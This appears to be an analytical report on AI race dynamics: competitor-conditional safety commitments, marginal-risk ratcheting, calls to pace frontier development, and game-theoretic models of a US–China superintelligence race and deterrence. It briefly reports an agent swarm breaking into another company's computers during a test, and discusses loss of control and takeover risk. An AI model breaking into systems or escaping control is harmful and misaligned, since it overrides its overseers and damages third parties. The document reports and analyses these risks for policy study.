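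The evidence puts Anthropic's models close to the threshold. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's private data, concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed it, though it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's own figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, where 2 would count as crossing. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

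Even if Anthropic has such a model soon, its promise to delay while in the lead may never apply. The promise requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, and Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (reported in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic would then be left with its promise to match competitors who have strong safeguards.

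### Two labs that are level

Suppose two identical labs, A and B, both follow Anthropic's rules. Both have highly capable models, neither is ahead, and each can see how good the other's safeguards are. In that case, only the rule about matching competitors can force a delay.

| | B has strong safeguards | B has weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **A has strong safeguards** | Both must keep them | B must delay until it matches A. A may relax |
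| **A has weak safeguards** | A must delay until it matches B. B may relax | Neither has to delay |

If both labs start with strong safeguards, neither can weaken them without having to delay, and if one improves its safeguards, the other must catch up. If both start with weak safeguards, neither has to do anything. The labs could have the same rules and intentions in both cases, so the starting point decides the outcome. The labs are like the two hunters in the trust dilemma, who can settle into hunting either the stag together or hares apart.

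The mixed cases are more encouraging. If A has strong safeguards and B doesn't, B must delay until it has caught up, so a lab that goes first can get the other to follow. But the rules don't require either lab to go first. They also allow A to abandon its safeguards while B is still working on its own, since A's only competitor doesn't yet have strong ones. If A does that, B can stop working on its safeguards too.

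The rule gets weaker as more labs build highly capable models. Anthropic has to match its competitors only if all of those with such models have strong safeguards, so one careless lab is enough to free Anthropic from the obligation. Anthropic gave up its older promises because it didn't want the least careful developer to set the pace, but under the newer rule that developer determines how much Anthropic has to do.

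The labs in the example can also see each other's safeguards, which real labs mostly can't. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know whether one of the three situations applies, and will have to use its judgement. The wording favours finding no obligation, because Anthropic needs strong evidence before it has one. If two labs have excellent safeguards but can't prove it, neither has promised the other anything.

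If one lab pulls ahead, the promise to delay while in the lead applies, but only for as long as the lead lasts. For example, a lab that is three months ahead and needs five months to make its model safe could delay for about three months and then proceed with the safety work unfinished. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the size of the lead also limits how careful the leader is.

These are minimum obligations, and Anthropic says in the same appendix that it would strongly consider pausing to improve safety even in situations the rules don't cover. That statement may well be sincere, but a competitor deciding whether to slow down can't rely on it as it could on a promise.

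### Measuring risk against the competition

Safety commitments that depend on what competitors do require a change in how a lab measures risk. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic aimed to reduce the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level. A lab can instead measure *marginal risk*, the risk its model adds compared with a stated baseline, such as the models competitors have already released.

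OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar clauses. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a highly dangerous system without comparable protection. It must judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommends certain safeguards for the whole industry because they do much less good if only some developers adopt them. It adds that its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

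OpenAI's requirement to keep its safeguards above the other developer's is useful because two labs that both followed it could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other. The lab with the weaker safeguards could never use the other as an excuse. Both could still lower their safeguards in response to a third, reckless lab, as long as they stayed just above it. Google DeepMind's wording is looser and doesn't give even this protection.

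These clauses are common. In October 2025 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, found that the safety frameworks of at least six of thirteen companies referred to risk relative to competitors. GovAI warned that measuring risk this way can raise the total risk.

A slow ratchet is one way for that to happen. Suppose that each of two labs will accept any change that raises the total risk by no more than 5%, which sounds modest. One lab loosens a safeguard and the risk rises by 5%. Its competitor takes the new level as its baseline and does the same, and so on. After ten such steps the total risk is:

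1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

That is 63% higher than at the start, although neither lab ever approved a single rise of more than 5%. In Glover's example, a hundred bandits similarly take the villagers' entire lunches, although each bandit takes only one bean from each villager.

A fixed baseline would prevent this. If both labs had measured every change against the original level, the second step would have brought the total rise to 10.25% and broken the limit. Anthropic uses a fixed baseline elsewhere in the same policy. To judge whether a model could replace the scarce experts that a weapons programme needs, it suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Competitors can't shift that baseline by releasing riskier models.

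Treating other labs' behaviour as given is also a problem. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as one that takes account of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Some of those risks look unavoidable to Anthropic, but if the other labs are watching Anthropic and making the same calculation, each lab would be treating as unavoidable a risk that its own choices help create.

Anthropic has adopted some rules that make the argument harder to misuse. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the risk report needs approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help keep the company to its mission. Anthropic must also explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors', and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even where its own contribution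 is small. These rules would make a slide easier to notice, including for Anthropic's own staff, but they don't set a level of total risk at which Anthropic has to stop.

### Criticism and defence of version 3

GovAI objected that, by Anthropic's own logic, it should advocate more strongly for regulation. If a company can't adopt the necessary safeguards because its competitors might not, someone needs the power to make all of them do so. Anthropic agrees with much of this, and writes in the policy that the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant frontier developers. But the policy describes Anthropic's internal measures in much more detail than what it will do to bring about that oversight.

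GovAI also partly defended the change, and there is a good case for doing so. If Anthropic would have broken its promise to pause when the time came, withdrawing it in advance did less damage, because governments and competitors can now plan around what the company is likely to do. A conditional promise can also be the right one to make. In a trust dilemma, a hunter who says "I'll hunt the stag if you will" is reasonable, and his offer makes it more likely that the two will catch the stag together.

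Holden Karnofsky, who worked on version 3 at Anthropic, gave a different defence. He sees the policy partly as a way to test practices that could later become law. If several large developers already use a safeguard, lawmakers will find it easier to require it from everyone, even if the original commitment was not ironclad. There is some evidence for this view. Rivals soon had similar policies, and Anthropic points out that California, New York and the European Union have since begun requiring developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk.

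Karnofsky's point is stronger for easy safeguards than for burdensome ones. Companies readily copied the practice of publishing a safety framework, which takes little effort. Nobody has yet shown that a company will copy a safeguard that delays its best model by six months. A practice can become a legal minimum without an unconditional promise behind it, but some company has to follow it first. If every company makes burdensome safeguards conditional on what competitors do, lawmakers may have no working example to point to.

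### From "untenable" to slowing down

In January 2026, a month before version 3, Amodei published an essay called "The Adolescence of Technology". In it he called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "untenable". He argued that if one company didn't build it, others would do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He wanted governments to intervene as surgically as possible. A passage in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz's long discussion of the essay, shows that Amodei already wanted a mix of voluntary steps by companies and government rules that bind everyone.

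In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI development. In September Amodei used their phrase for his own essay, writing that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models.

Amodei gave two reasons for the change. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that in July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. This made him worry that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He said he had not favoured a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to reveal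 much about the dangers. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are an almost endless source of insight, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

These are good reasons to think slowing down has become more valuable, but they don't answer his January objection that it wouldn't work because others would carry on. Between January and September, though, more people said they would join in. The July signatories worked at several companies, and Axios reported in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had all backed Amodei's September call. If so, the competitors who had made slowing down untenable were now asking for it too, and the problem had begun to look less like a prisoner's dilemma and more like a trust dilemma.

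Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-level access so they can check whether it keeps its commitments. Companies in democratic countries then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators immediately, whatever its competitors did, and Amodei has since written that the evaluators have begun work.

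For a while that looked like the limit of what Anthropic would do alone. In October it published the filing for its stock market launch. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not pace itself beyond the evaluators unless the whole industry did. He also took it to mean that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to build better AI, the process Amodei wanted to slow down.

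On 30 November Amodei went further, saying that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others. It will also try out a 14-day wait between training each model that advances the frontier and using it in research to make later models more capable.

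In the same essay, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, auditing and embedded evaluators at all frontier developers. It would also control the pace of frontier development as a whole and limit how fast AI can improve itself, perhaps by requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model could help build the next one. He has changed his mind about slowing down, but he still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

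OpenAI made its own proposal the same day. According to "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get" (The Next Web, November 2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the labs agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To go past each limit, a lab would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

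On 4 December Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, replied in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier". He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. If he is right, the proposal could fail the effects test, because labs could stay within the limit while making their models more powerful in ways that perplexity doesn't measure.

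### Which steps wait for others

| Step | Who acts | Does it wait for others? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic | No |
| Delay of at least six weeks to the next model's training | Anthropic | No |
| 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones | Anthropic, as an experiment | No |
| 60- to 90-day wait | All frontier developers | Yes, for a law |
| Common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress | Companies in democracies | Yes, for each other and in part for governments |
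| Limits on how far AI may exceed human ability | All labs that agree | Yes, for an agreement |
| Coordination with authoritarian countries | Governments | Yes, for each other |

The six-week delay matters because Anthropic made a real sacrifice without waiting for anyone else to do the same. Amodei calls it "very substantial", and by his own account of the race he is right. For a lab three months ahead of its nearest competitor, six weeks is nearly half the lead. Investors didn't seem to mind, and Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence about the long-term effects. Still, a lab can evidently slow down by several weeks on its own without immediate disaster, which Amodei's claim in January gave no reason to expect.

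The gap between Anthropic's own 14-day wait and the 60 to 90 days it proposes for everyone roughly indicates how much longer it thinks it could wait if its competitors had to do the same. Proposing a wait at least four times as long as its own need not be hypocritical, though some critics will see it that way, because a rule can be good for everyone to follow and ruinous for one person to follow alone. One of Parfit's fishermen could campaign for a catch limit while still fishing as hard as he can, without contradicting himself. His position would be undermined only if he also claimed that he should have the biggest boat because he was the most careful fisherman. Anthropic makes a similar claim, so the steps it takes alone need to be large enough to set it apart from its competitors.

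The evaluators could do more for the rest of the plan than the delays could, because they produce the kind of evidence that Anthropic's promises about competitors need. If every frontier lab admitted evaluators and let them publish their findings, two labs with strong safeguards could prove it to each other, and the obligation to match would apply. For now, Anthropic's own evaluators mainly help others judge Anthropic, and they can't tell Anthropic whether OpenAI's safeguards are any good. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September, advocates similar steps across the industry, so this part of the plan may spread.

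Anthropic's other unilateral option is to stop trying to lead. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in front. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that by leading, Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad bargain because he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. Someone who rates those standards more highly could reasonably disagree. But Amodei's case for staying in front depends on a lab losing a lot of influence by coming second, and nobody has measured that loss. His evidence is mostly about recruitment. He says that when candidates tell a company they turned it down because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, the company almost always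 becomes more interested in that practice, but this could happen even if Anthropic didn't have the most powerful model.

The larger steps depend on governments, which Amodei doesn't expect to act quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026). If AI progress really has begun to move twice as fast, a law that takes two years to pass would arrive after four years' worth of progress at the old pace. Until governments act, the labs will have only the limits they are willing to accept alone.

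## Racing another country to superintelligence

The last step of Amodei's plan depends on democratic governments reaching an understanding with authoritarian ones. Advocates of a national race expect any such understanding to fail, and they want the United States to build superintelligence before China does. A lab founder who uses the race argument has to claim that he is more careful than his rivals. The national version needs only the claim that American dominance would be better than Chinese dominance, which many more people accept. It goes as follows:

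1. The first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, enough to overpower any rival, even one with nuclear weapons.
2. Governments understand this or soon will, so China will try to build it.
3. A Chinese victory would be a disaster for freedom everywhere.
4. No treaty would reliably prevent one.
5. So the United States should build superintelligence first.

### The case for winning

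Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out an influential version in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his series *Situational Awareness* (2024). His main illustration is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with technology 20 or 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, even though Iraq had had plenty of time to dig in. Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks, compared with the coalition's 31. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a country only a year or two ahead could have a similar advantage. He thinks it could even disarm a nuclear power by finding its submarines with better sensors and disabling its land-based missiles with swarms of tiny drones.

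He didn't take an American victory for granted. In ten years China had built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and he thought Chinese spies could easily steal American labs' algorithms. He also thought a treaty would be too easy to break. In the 1980s the superpowers could safely reduce their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated by building a few more would have gained little. With AI, a country that cheated could win outright if a few months' lead is decisive.

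Aschenbrenner adds that a large lead would make AI safer, because a country two years ahead can spend six months making sure it controls its systems, which a country two months ahead can't do. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a guarantee of noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits if China accepted rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous AI.

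In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also came out in favour of racing. The top recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission's definition of AGI includes surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task, which comes close to superintelligence. It wanted Congress to allow long-term contracts with AI and data centre companies, and to have the Pentagon give their supplies national priority. All 12 commissioners approved the report. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in The Obsolete Newsletter, called the commission's evidence for a race "threadbare".

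When Axios (2025) asked about humans losing control, the commissioner Michael Kuiken agreed that there were risks along the way but said he would take American democracy over the Chinese government "any day of the week". But if nobody can control a system, it hardly matters which government built it. Kuiken had also told his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time with how advanced it was. Musk gave OpenAI similar advice about DeepMind, and both pieces of advice bias the decision towards racing.

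### How the assumptions turn against the race

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant the advocates' assumptions that superintelligence would give its first builder a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to protect their own survival. They argue that if these assumptions hold, a race would be extremely dangerous. This internal critique applies what this report calls the premise test.

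If an American project could disable China's nuclear weapons, it would threaten China's survival, and a rational Chinese government would consider stopping the project before it got that far. China could use cyberattacks, or bomb data centres and chip factories, hoping the United States wouldn't risk a nuclear war in response. An advocate who says that the United States could never tolerate a Chinese lead has little reason to expect China to tolerate an American one. Aschenbrenner himself writes that, at least initially, "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous".

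Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not attack a US superintelligence project, and each raises a problem for advocates of racing. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to. The United States might keep its project secret, but the project would need vast amounts of power, chips and construction, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or China might not attack because it expected to win the race. In that case the race would be close, and neither country would have the comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner relies on for safety.

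There are reasons to doubt that China would attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, treat war as one of three dangers, along with losing the race and losing control of the technology. But they think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and they find it hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over apparently harmless research. Still, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and an AI that was visibly improving itself might alarm a government just as much. These doubts also give the advocates of racing limited help, because a government that thinks superintelligence is science fiction isn't racing to build it. To keep their assumptions and still expect peace, the advocates have to rely on China fearing American retaliation more than it fears American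 victory.

The same assumptions make it more likely that the winner would lose control of its AI. If AI improved gradually, China could catch up or intervene before anyone had a decisive advantage, so the argument for racing depends on a sudden leap. A sudden leap leaves little time to check whether methods that controlled weaker systems still work, and competition leaves even less. Losing control would also be more dangerous, because a system that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman claim only that people who expect a decisive advantage should worry more about losing control than people who don't. They don't estimate how likely it is.

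Even if a superintelligence stayed under control, the few people who controlled it, perhaps a company's executives or part of the security establishment, would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country, which would make a coup much easier. So the race has trouble with the means test as well. Aschenbrenner fears a dictator whose robot soldiers never disobey, but his own plan would give a few Americans similar power, and Katzke and Futerman expect that a race would force them to work quickly and in secret. He hopes that American constitutional traditions would restrain them, which is reasonable, since a country with working courts and elections is more likely to restrain its leaders than a one-party state is. But Katzke and Futerman doubt that any institution could restrain power on that scale.

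### When racing is still rational

Racing can be very dangerous and still be the best choice if holding back is worse. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it estimates a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, leading either to loss of control or to Chinese domination. A government that considers those outcomes equally bad will go ahead, because a 10% chance of disaster is better than a 20% chance.

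The answer changes if domination is much less bad than extinction. Suppose that China would also have a 10% chance of losing control, and that domination is only a fraction, *f*, as bad as extinction. The expected cost of holding back is then:

0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9*f*)

The loss from going ahead is 0.1, which equals the loss from holding back when *f* is about 0.44. Even with these figures, someone who thinks Chinese domination would be less than 44% as bad as extinction should hold back.

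An agreement could also reduce the 20%. Whether one could last depends on which game the two countries are playing. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, each side will break the agreement when it can. Katzke and Futerman argue that it is a trust dilemma, with payoffs like these (the American payoff comes first):

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
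| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Their description of the game requires the 0 and the 2 to be in this order, but their printed table, read in the usual way, swaps them.

Let *q* be the chance that China holds back. Holding back is worth 10*q* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is better whenever *q* is greater than 1/9, or about 11%. On these payoffs, the United States could be right to hold back even if it thought China would probably cheat.

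The low threshold depends on the payoffs chosen, though. Katzke and Futerman point out that it falls as mutual restraint becomes more attractive compared with a race. But it rises as holding back alone becomes worse. If the lone cooperator gets −50 instead of 0, the United States should hold back only if it is at least 86% sure that China will too. Advocates of racing think holding back alone would be terrible, so they have a reason to demand much better evidence that China will hold back. Katzke and Futerman can answer that a race also ends with one side defeated and possibly everyone dead, so holding back alone may not be much worse.

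Even moderately good evidence may be hard to get. Katzke and Futerman cite work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheats also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence could be an exception, since the data centres would be easy to see from outside and no economy would yet depend on the technology. Their argument was more persuasive in 2024 than it is now, when the companies closest to building superintelligence sell AI to the public from the same kinds of data centres. They also concede that a project would be easier to hide if better algorithms reduced the computing power it needed, or if developers could spread the training over many sites.

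### Four strategic worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a more detailed model. Two of the paper's seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, but the model still allows for racing in many cases.

Two countries each choose to race or to pause. Four quantities determine which is better:

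- the capability gap, Δ, between the frontrunner and the laggard
- the winner's advantage, *W*, from 0 (winning makes no difference) to 1 (winner takes all)
- the cost of losing control, *C*
- technological uncertainty, σ, which makes it harder to predict who will win

Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe is worth −*C* to both countries. A country that pauses is slower but completely safe, while one that races is faster but has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. Roussel and colleagues take the 15% figure from surveys of AI researchers. Of more than 2,700 researchers surveyed, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale.

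Take two equal countries, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to about 82%, so racing is worth:

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*)

When *C* is 1, this comes to 0.57, and racing is worthwhile. When *C* is 5, it comes to 0.08, and pausing is better if the other country also pauses.

Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four "worlds". In *Preemption*, the only stable outcome is that both countries race. In *Trust*, both racing and both pausing are stable outcomes. In *Subversion*, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. In *Safe Harmony*, both pause. The table uses their formulas to give the values of *C* that produce each world for three sizes of lead, still with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1.

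| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| **73%** | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| **88%** | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

The race argument survives in Preemption, where a government can fully understand the danger and still be right to race, given its own priorities. In Safe Harmony, a moratorium holds without requiring trust. In Trust, it holds only if each side is confident enough in the other. The confidence required varies widely, so calling the race a trust dilemma doesn't settle whether to cooperate. For equal countries, the required confidence is 79% when *C* is 2, 20% when *C* is 5 and 3% when *C* is 8.

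Pausing becomes easier if winning matters less or the result is harder to predict. For equal countries, doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the boundary of Safe Harmony from 8.9 to about 2.2, because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins.

An advocate of racing could use this model against *The Manhattan Trap*. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments consider domination as bad as losing control. In the model, with *W* = 1, that assumption makes *C* = 0, which puts two equal countries in a true prisoner's dilemma. The papers reach different results because they mean different things by restraint. Katzke and Futerman assume that if both countries hold back, nobody builds superintelligence and neither country dominates the other, whereas in Roussel and colleagues' model a pause makes the technology safe but one country still eventually wins it. A government that fears domination most might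 therefore see no point in a temporary pause but still want a lasting ban.

Subversion gives some support to Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead improves safety. With an 88% chance of winning and *C* at 2.5, the frontrunner's lead is large enough for it to pause while the laggard races. The chance of catastrophe is then about 6%, compared with 15% if both race. But the model treats the lead as fixed, and if a country speeds up to gain one, its rival may speed up too.

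Rendall and colleagues also question what Aschenbrenner would do with the lead. His plan assumes that China wouldn't attack before the United States had won, that it would then accept American terms, and that the American government would care about a safety regime. China would also have to believe a promise of noninterference from a country strong enough to break it. If China doubted the promise, the prospect of a deal wouldn't remove its reason to attack.

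Some of the model's limitations favour pausing. It optimistically assumes that pausing eliminates the risk of catastrophe. It also treats the race as a single decision by two countries, and its authors expect that adding countries would make a moratorium harder to sustain.

Governments' choices also depend on how bad they *believe* losing control would be. Roussel and colleagues think this concern is growing, citing the 2023 open letters, the declaration 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the AI safety institutes that followed. But most of their evidence about governments dates from 2023 and 2024, and Rendall and colleagues find that the current Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would have the right goals.

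### Would victory be decisive, and is China racing?

Critics can also reject the advocates' assumptions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, grant most of them at first and question them later. Both also worked on the triple-risk paper, and Dung is an author of the four-worlds model, so the three papers are not independent opinions. *Against racing to AGI* starts from the game as advocates see it and changes one payoff at a time. The table shows what a country gets in each situation.

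| | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The advocates' view** | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| **Racing is more dangerous than they think** | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **Victory may not be decisive** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **Cooperation has benefits of its own** | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The game starts as a prisoner's dilemma and ends as a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the payoffs matters, and the order shows which steps change the game. Making a race more dangerous for both sides leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma. Even after the next change, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the other side races. Holding back becomes the better reply to a cooperative rival only in the last row, where cooperation brings benefits such as shared safety research and more time for institutions to adapt. Those benefits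 are plausible, but the two governments would have to cooperate before they could get them.

Their doubts about a decisive victory are more damaging. To win decisively, a country might need an AI many steps more advanced than its rival's, and that lead is hard to keep when the rival can steal models, learn from their outputs or sabotage data centres. Mass-producing weapons also takes factories and time. Very rapid self-improvement might overcome these obstacles, but it would also raise the chance that nobody stayed in control.

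These doubts about whether winning would be decisive weaken *The Manhattan Trap* as well as the race argument, because China has less reason to bomb a project that wouldn't threaten its survival. A critic can argue that racing risks war because winning would be decisive, or that racing gains little because it wouldn't be. Either objection is a problem for advocates of racing, but the critic can't use both at full strength.

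Advocates also assume that China is racing or soon will be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI and researchers still moved between countries. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw no clear public sign that China was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks people and organisations associated with the United States have constructed almost the whole story of such a race. The American government hasn't consistently acted as if it believed the story either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. China could have a secret programme, as Kuiken might point out, but advocates who think so can't also rely on an American project staying secret.

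### Deterrence by sabotage

Some people think racing is too dangerous but don't trust an agreement either. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (an AI entrepreneur) proposed that major powers deter each other instead. They worry that officials in a race might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

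Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain how mutually assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a proposal named after the Cold War doctrine of mutually assured destruction, would deter countries from building superintelligence. Any country that tried would expect its rivals to wreck the project, by covert sabotage or open cyberattacks if possible and by bombing data centres as a last resort.

Deterrence does better than racing on the adoption test. If both countries race, both are in more danger, but if they successfully deter each other, neither builds superintelligence.

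The premise test is harder for MAIM to pass. It works only if a government would rather attack a rival's data centres than let the rival win, and Katzke and Futerman use that same willingness to show that a race could start a war. Under MAIM, though, the threat is supposed to make the attack unnecessary. Nuclear deterrence has the same structure, so the policy isn't incoherent, but it depends on the threat being clear and nobody making a mistake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of a government that wrongly believes its rival is training a dangerous system in a particular data centre and considers firing missiles at it. A government that doesn't know about the policy, or doesn't believe in it, could also cross the threshold for an attack without realising.

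The policy may also weaken itself over time. Each country has a reason to protect its data centres, and AI can help by finding and fixing security flaws. If the protection became good enough to stop cyberattacks and covert sabotage, bombing would be the only threat left. Better algorithms and chips would reduce the need for huge data centres, making projects easier to hide and therefore harder to bomb.

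This makes deterrence more promising as a way to buy time than as a permanent arrangement. Suppose, for illustration, that deterrence has a 2% chance of failing each year. The chance of at least one failure is then about 18% over ten years and 64% over fifty. A decade might be long enough to learn how to control superintelligence or to negotiate a treaty. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence and cooperation could help each other in this way, but they warn that too much hostility could make cooperation impossible. They can't say whether deterrence or a race carries the higher risk of nuclear war.

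### What the talks of autumn 2026 settled

When Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September 2026, he urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). The two leaders did agree to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). When they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump rejected global regulation and Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

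After that meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither side had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

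The military agreement limits, at most, how the two countries use AI in war, so both could keep to it while racing to superintelligence at full speed. The safety channel is more relevant to the dangers of a race. A government could use it to ask about something alarming in the other's data centres before deciding whether to attack, which would help whether they were racing, deterring each other or trying to cooperate.

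China's leader asked for safeguards and the American president resisted them, which doesn't fit well with the argument that the United States must race because China will. Xi may sincerely prefer mutual restraint, but he may also be in the position of the laggard in the Subversion world, who gains most when the frontrunner slows down and he doesn't. The United States could learn more about his intentions by proposing inspections of the largest data centres in both countries, since a government that planned to cheat would have a strong reason to refuse. An honest government might also refuse if the inspections would expose its military secrets.

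## Accelerationism, dispersed power and concentrated compute

A government could learn a lot by inspecting the largest data centres, because a few companies own most of the world's AI *compute*, the chips and computing time used to train and run AI models. This concentration is also awkward for accelerationists, who fear central control of AI more than AI itself.

### The case for speed

The online movement effective accelerationism (e/acc) took shape in 2022. Its fullest early statement is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Beff Jezos and bayeslord published under those pseudonyms that July. Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the AI start-up Extropic. The hosts of the podcast Bankless call him a founding father of the movement.

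Verdon and bayeslord start from thermodynamics. They believe matter tends to rearrange itself to capture more free energy (energy that can do work), and that life, intelligence and capitalism all grew out of this tendency. They see a market as a form of intelligence that keeps moving resources to whoever uses them best. E/acc aims to speed the process up.

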